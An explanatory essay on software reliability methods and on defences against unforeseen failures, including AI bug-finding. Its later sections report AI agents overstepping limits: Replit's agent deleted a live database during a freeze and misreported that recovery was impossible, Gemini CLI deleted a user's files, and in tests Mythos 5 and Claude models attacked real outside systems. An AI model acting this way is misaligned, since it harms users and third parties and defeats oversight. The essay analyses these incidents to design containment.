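If engineers cannot show that one program is reliable enough, they might combine several. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote on their outputs. If three programs each fail independently in one of every 1,000 cases, at least two fail on the same case about three times in a million.

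Knight and Leveson tested this reasoning in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities independently wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each program. The programs were individually very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as independence would predict from their separate failure rates.

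The published counts also show how much voting would have reduced failures. A single program failed about 700 of the million tests on average. If the failures were independent, at least two programs in a randomly chosen group of three would fail together on about one test, a 700-fold reduction. The actual average was about 37 tests, so voting would have reduced failures about 19-fold, which is a large improvement but much smaller than 700-fold.

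Programmers who never speak to one another can still fail together because some inputs are hard for everyone. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input. The chance that two programs both fail is the average of θ² over all inputs:

E(θ²) = (E(θ))² + Var(θ)

The first term is the rate expected if the programs failed independently, and the second is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, each program fails on a tenth of those, and no program fails on the rest. Each program then fails once in 1,000 cases. Two programs fail together once in 10,000 cases (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1), compared with once in a million if their failures were independent.

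Supporters of N-version programming objected that the students were inexperienced and lacked strict enough rules for keeping their designs different. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse their critics of misdescribing the experiment, which tested only whether versions fail independently. They had not claimed that extra versions were useless. The critics could still be right about how much a stricter process might improve the results. But Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced the failures to the underlying faults and concluded that measures such as using different programming languages would not have helped much.

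Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports new interest in N-version programming, because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce. It is also doubtful that these versions fail independently. Kim, Garg and colleagues' *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time.

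### What a proof settles

A proof can cover every possible input to a program rather than the single input covered by a test. In *formal verification*, engineers write the specification as a mathematical statement, and a program called a proof checker confirms each step of an argument that the code satisfies the specification.

Proof does remove faults. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested compilers with randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 bugs. But about six years of processor time exposed no wrong translations in the part of the CompCert compiler that its developers had proved correct, although the tests did find errors in unproved parts.

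Fonseca and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, by testing them and reading their code. They found 16, none of them in the protocols that the proofs covered. Eleven were in the code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. For example, Chapar's proof relied on the network not duplicating messages, which the reference model would class as a domain assumption, but the system used a network protocol that allows duplicates.

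Until recently, proofs took experts so long to write that few programs had them. AI models now write many of them. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean.

If a proof checker is sound and a proof adds no assumptions of its own, the theorem holds whether a person or a model wrote the proof. People still have to read the theorem, because it may leave out a requirement. Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires the output to be in order but doesn't require it to contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and the proof is very short. A model rewarded for finished proofs is pushed toward that program, just as GenProg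 was pushed toward deleting features.

The boundary between proved and unproved code also matters for AI-written programs. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), Kiran Gopinathan describes testing lean-zip, a file compression program that AI agents had written and verified. More than 100 million automated test runs exposed a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs and a crash in a part of lean-zip that nobody had verified. The tests found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code.

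### What AI bug-finding has changed

AI models have also become much better at finding faults in programs. In April 2026 Mozilla released fixes for 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found. An earlier Claude model had found 22 a few months before. Mozilla's engineers and outside researchers had been testing Firefox for years, so when a search finds no more faults, the program may still contain some that the searcher wasn't able to find.

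Anthropic also reported that Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Developers often judge tests by the share of a program's lines they run. The FFmpeg case shows how weak this measure is, because a faulty line can work correctly until it receives a combination of values it handles wrongly.

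These searches work best when a failure is easy to recognise, such as a crash or an attempt to read forbidden memory. The same kind of search might have found no fault in the A320's braking logic, because the logic did what its specification required.

Finding faults faster also leads to more repairs, and a repair can introduce a new fault. Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, writes that AI models found thousands of vulnerabilities within a few months and that having less time to prepare each patch increases the risk of human error. The US director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, linked the outages of November 2026 to patching on a much larger scale. There is little evidence for this link. The fault behind the Microsoft outage did come from a Windows fix, but the fault had been dormant since July, and the grounding of US flights began with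 a faulty router.

### What each method takes for granted

Each of these methods starts from something that it does not check, and an error there can remain however carefully people apply the method.

| Method | What it takes for granted | What it can miss as a result |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA | The list of parts or steps | Harm while every part works, or a step that nobody listed |
| STPA | The losses and connections that analysts include | A loss nobody named, or a connection nobody drew, such as sound between a speaker and a disk |
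| Trial without failures | Future use will resemble the trial | A trigger that the trial did not include, such as a leap day |
| Several versions with a vote | The specification they share | A wrong specification, which all versions follow |
| Proof | The theorem, its assumptions and the checker | A missing clause or a false assumption about the world |
| AI bug-finding | A way to recognise a failure | Harmful behaviour that looks correct |

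The infusion pump that takes a patient's weight in kilograms without showing the unit would pass most of these checks. If a nurse typed the weight in pounds, three independently written programs would all calculate the same overdose, and a proof that the pump delivers the calculated rate would still be valid. A trial with engineers would probably miss the problem, because they would know which unit to use. A trial with nurses who had never seen the pump might expose it, if someone compared the typed weights with the patients' actual weights.

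## How can systems be built so that an unforeseen failure does less harm?

A small syringe can limit the harm from an infusion pump failure, even one that nobody foresaw. If the syringe holds only four hours' supply of a drug, the patient cannot receive more than that before a nurse changes it, whether the cause is a weight entered in pounds instead of kilograms, a key that registers twice or something nobody considered. However, nurses have to change small syringes more often, and four hours' supply could still be dangerous if the pump delivered it in ten minutes. Engineers have other defences that work without predicting the cause, but these have drawbacks too.

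### Stopping safely

George Westinghouse's automatic air brake, developed in the 1870s, uses air pressure in a pipe along the train to keep the brakes off. If the pipe bursts or a carriage breaks away, the pressure falls and the brakes come on. Westinghouse did not have to list every way the pipe could lose pressure, because they all have the same safe result.

Shutting a system down when something fails works only if stopping is safe. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, and Ariane 5 was lost because its processors shut down. Even stopping a train can cause problems. On 9 August 2019, the frequency of Britain's electricity supply dropped after several generators cut out, and dozens of commuter trains around London shut down to protect their equipment. Many could not move again until a technician arrived, so passengers were stuck for hours.

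Designers of security software have to decide what it does when it breaks. It can *fail closed*, which blocks everyone, or *fail open*, which lets everyone in. Hochstein describes this as a trade-off between security and availability. Cloudflare's bot detector in effect failed closed in November 2025. If it had failed open, visitors would have reached the sites, but so would the bots. Failing open might suit a newspaper better than a shop under attack.

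A *hardware interlock* physically prevents a dangerous action whatever the software does. When someone opens the door of a microwave oven, a switch cuts the power to the part that produces the microwaves. The Therac-25 lacked circuits of this kind. But interlocks also rely on assumptions, which can be wrong. A similar lock on the A320's spoilers kept them down at Warsaw when the crew needed them. People also bypass interlocks that get in their way.

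A *watchdog timer* restarts a computer unless the program resets the timer at regular intervals, so it can end a hang whatever the cause. In July 1997, such a check repeatedly restarted NASA's Mars Pathfinder lander because an urgent task was waiting for a minor one to release shared data, while other tasks kept interrupting the minor one. The lander lost the rest of the day's work with each restart, but it stayed in contact, and engineers reproduced the fault on Earth and sent up a correction. A watchdog does not help when a program resets the timer on schedule but gives wrong answers, as the Patriot's software might have done. Restarting also does little good if the cause remains, as Microsoft found with its gateway servers.

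### Releasing changes gradually

In a *staged release*, developers send a change to a few machines, watch for trouble, and continue only if they see none. Otherwise they *roll back* to the previous version. They don't need to predict what might go wrong, but the trouble has to appear while they are still watching.

Cloudflare already released its software in stages, but not its configuration changes. According to InfoQ (2026), changes that reached hundreds of data centres almost at once caused both the November outage and another on 5 December 2025, which affected about 28 per cent of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. If the December change had gone to 1 per cent of the network first and done the same damage there, it would have affected about 0.3 per cent of applications. After these outages, the company began a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small"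 to release configuration changes in stages too. When a change is meant to improve security, a slower release leaves customers exposed for longer.

Google released new code for its cloud service region by region but did not do the same with the data that activated it, which led to a worldwide outage. According to Google's report, quoted by Willison (2025), the code went out from 29 May 2025 without trouble because nothing yet made it run. On 12 June a change to the policy data triggered it. The system copies such data around the world almost instantly, and the code crashed because it had no proper error handling, according to a further extract from the report on the status page of Ventrata, a ticketing company. Google had included an off switch, but not a setting to turn the feature on in one region at a time.

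Rolling back has limits too. The old version may not be able to read data the new one has written, and a change may be too old to reverse quickly, as happened at Microsoft.

Work on these defences can itself cause an outage. On 20 February 2026, a change meant to automate the removal of customers' internet addresses from Cloudflare's network went wrong. Cloudflare had made the change under its Code Orange programme to replace a risky manual process (Cloudflare, 2026). That May, the company declared the programme complete and its network stronger (*Code Orange*, 2026). That may well be true, but large outages are too rare for a few months of experience to confirm it.

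### Keeping a fault local

The British power cut of August 2019 is also an example of *load shedding*, in which a system drops some of its work to save the rest. Automatic switches cut off about 5 per cent of demand, which left more than a million customers without power for up to about 45 minutes. If the frequency had kept falling, more generators might have disconnected and far more people would have lost power. But the switches cut off whole districts, including the one containing Newcastle Airport.

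A computer service can reject requests in the same way, before an overload becomes self-sustaining. But rejecting a request also takes some work. Suppose a service can answer 1,000 requests a second, and rejecting one takes a tenth as much work as answering it. If A requests arrive each second and the service answers s of them, then at full capacity:

s + 0.1(A − s) = 1,000

Suppose a server has the capacity to answer 1,000 requests, and rejecting a request takes a tenth as much work as answering one. If 2,000 requests arrive, it can answer about 889. If 10,000 arrive, it can answer none, because rejecting requests uses all its capacity. Operators therefore try to reject excess requests as early and with as little work as possible.

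Engineers can also divide a system so that a fault stays in one part. Suppose a service has eight servers, and something in one customer's requests crashes any server that handles them. If every customer uses all eight servers, everyone loses service. If engineers instead group the servers into four pairs and assign each customer to a pair, only a quarter of customers lose service.

Amazon's engineers have described a further improvement called *shuffle sharding*, which spreads customers across every possible pair of servers. There are 28 ways to choose two servers from eight (8 × 7 ÷ 2), so if two servers fail, only about one customer in 28 loses both of theirs. Another 12 in 28 lose one server and can continue if their other one can handle the extra work. But if their traffic overloads the remaining servers, the failure spreads, much as it did at Microsoft. Shuffle sharding also doesn't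 help if someone sends the same bad file to all eight servers.

### Breaking things on purpose

In *fault injection*, engineers deliberately cause faults to see whether the defences work. Around 2010 Netflix began running a program called Chaos Monkey, which switches off the company's servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. This tests error-handling code, which rarely runs otherwise and was involved in nearly all the catastrophic failures that Yuan and colleagues studied.

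Injecting faults at random leaves most combinations untried. In 2016 Peter Alvaro, a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and engineers at Netflix reported a more selective method. Starting the Netflix app involved about 100 services, so there were about 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of failures. The team cut these to about 200 experiments by working back from successful requests to the services they had needed. The experiments revealed 11 new ways a failure could stop customers from watching. This is good evidence that the method finds weaknesses, but it does not measure how many outages the method prevented. Companies that use fault injection often report fewer outages in surveys, but they may simply be better run.

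A deliberate fault can also cause the disaster that the test was meant to prevent. The 1986 Chernobyl accident began during a test of whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps after a loss of electricity. Netflix limited this danger by applying many of its injected faults to only a small share of requests. Testers also have to choose which faults to inject. They usually choose to stop a server completely, which would not reproduce a partial failure like the one at GitHub in October 2026.

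### The Replit deletion

These defences also apply to AI agents, whose mistakes are hard to list in advance. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent, which creates software from users' descriptions. SaaStr recounts that after nine days the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and given eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent then told him that the data could not be restored, but Fortune (2025) reports that he restored it himself.

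When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said that it had panicked. That is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything it has done. The agent may have made the false statement about recovery simply because it had no access to Replit's documentation on backups.

The freeze existed only as text in a conversation, and nothing in Replit's system enforced it. The version of the app that Lemkin was working on also shared a database with the live version. Developers often delete test data, and when the database is shared, the same command deletes real data.

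Replit has since separated the two. According to Replit's documentation, the agent can read an up-to-date copy of the live database but cannot modify the database itself. Changes to the database's structure take effect only when the user publishes the app, after Replit has flagged anything that might delete data and the user has approved it. If the user deletes the whole database by mistake, Replit can recover it within seven days.

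The limit on access would have prevented the deletion, whatever led the agent to attempt it. With a simple way to undo changes, the agent's false statement about recovery would have mattered much less. An approval step is weaker because it depends on the user understanding the question, and many people use Replit so that they don't have to understand databases. If a user renames a column and does not confirm the rename when Replit asks, the data in that column are lost.

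Keeping the databases separate seems to make the system only a little less useful. The agent cannot repair live data, so the user has to do it by hand, and the app may go offline briefly during publishing. But this separation protects only databases. Vanlightly mentions another case from the same month, in which Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted a user's files. That user needed a spare copy of the files or an agent that could not delete them.

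### The UK AI Security Institute test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models could carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026, during one such test on a simulated network, agents took unauthorised actions against real people outside that network. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unauthorised actions in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. These runs were not fully independent, because later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left online.

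AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute had switched on internet access so that the agents could download tools, and because a human attacker would have it. The agents therefore did not break out of anything. Faulty instructions in some runs also implied that the task had no permitted solution. The institute's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, about three days after the activity began.

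Without internet access, the agents could not have reached anyone outside, but the test would have been less realistic and might have underestimated what the models can do. Allowing only certain websites would have kept some of that realism. But programmers download tools from the same sites where they submit code, so the institute would also have needed to control what the agents sent.

Reversibility offers less protection here than it did at Replit. GitHub, which hosted the project, could remove what the agents had left behind, but once a person has read a message, nobody can undo that. Messages to outsiders are therefore a good place to require a person's approval. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to judge each one. Reviewing them all would take more than four hours, and the person would probably stop reading carefully long before the end. If only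 five cannot be undone, reviewing those would take two and a half minutes.

The institute had not told the model to leave real people alone, and doing so might have helped. But in simulated reruns, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A rule that the model has to apply itself is therefore a weak defence. The institute now holds that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

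The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) announced that the institute could resume most of its testing, with live monitoring, changes to how it designs tests, and tighter limits on internet access. The incident interrupted some of its most important work for about two months.

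Separating a system from others limits harm only if the separation works. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 test records, and the fourth was in records that the search had missed. A program that tried to reach an outside address before each run could have exposed the mistake at once.

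### Why "human error" is a poor place to stop

On 28 February 2017 an Amazon engineer mistyped a command and removed too many servers from S3, the company's storage service. Many websites that relied on it failed for about four hours. The cause was human error, but telling engineers to type more carefully would not stop someone from eventually making a similar mistake. Amazon changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to block any command that would leave too few. When it investigated why recovery had taken so long, it found that it had not fully restarted one of the affected subsystems for years.

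In a good incident review, the reviewers ask what people knew at the time and why their actions seemed reasonable to them. They also ask which defences worked, by what margin, and where else the same conditions exist. They make someone responsible for each change and for checking later that it worked. Somebody may still have been reckless, but people are less likely to tell reviewers what happened if they expect punishment for an honest mistake.

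An inquiry can end just as early with the conclusion that "the AI misbehaved". If Replit had stopped there, it would have left the shared database in place. AISI's review examined the institute's own decisions and found that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered soon enough as models became more capable. The review also recorded what had limited the damage, and concluded that in several cases more damage was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance. An organisation that reviews itself has a reason to be lenient, and the institute said it also intended to arrange an independent review.

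### How rarely lessons are kept

A review is of little use if nobody reads it before the next project. For *Learning From Software Failures* (2025), Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues interviewed ten engineers who write flight software at a national space research centre. They chose the centre because they expected such an organisation to learn from failures systematically, like the high-reliability organisations that the Berkeley group described. However, all ten engineers said that they had no formal process for reflecting on failures, and all had met the same kinds of failure repeatedly.

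Eight of the ten said that individuals decided whether to write a lesson down, and half said that lessons were not documented. The records that existed were scattered across bug reports, meeting notes and a wiki that few people used. Only five described applying past lessons, typically when they remembered a similar problem or knew where to look. Otherwise they asked the most senior engineer, whom everyone named as the person to go to. That engineer described one questionnaire for reflecting on failures and another for applying the lessons during design, but none of the others mentioned either.

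The engineers mostly blamed a lack of time. Funding usually ended with the project, just when a team would look back on it, and staff changed often. Some engineers attributed repeated failures to inexperienced junior colleagues. Anandayuvaraj and colleagues argue that this explanation is another version of "human error", because it hides the lack of any reliable way to pass on what senior engineers know.

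The study covers one department and relies on what people said, and two of the ten engineers were also co-authors. Five further interviews, in defence, healthcare, manufacturing and the car industry, produced similar findings. The researchers also note that no established way exists to measure the value of such learning, so they cannot say how many failures a better process would prevent.

The engineers described a few lessons that lasted. After one recurring problem, a team wrote a guideline for newcomers, and the problem did not come back. In another case, a project manager phoned the senior engineer because a satellite would not start. The engineer recognised the fault, which had been corrected three months earlier, so the centre set up a new test process.
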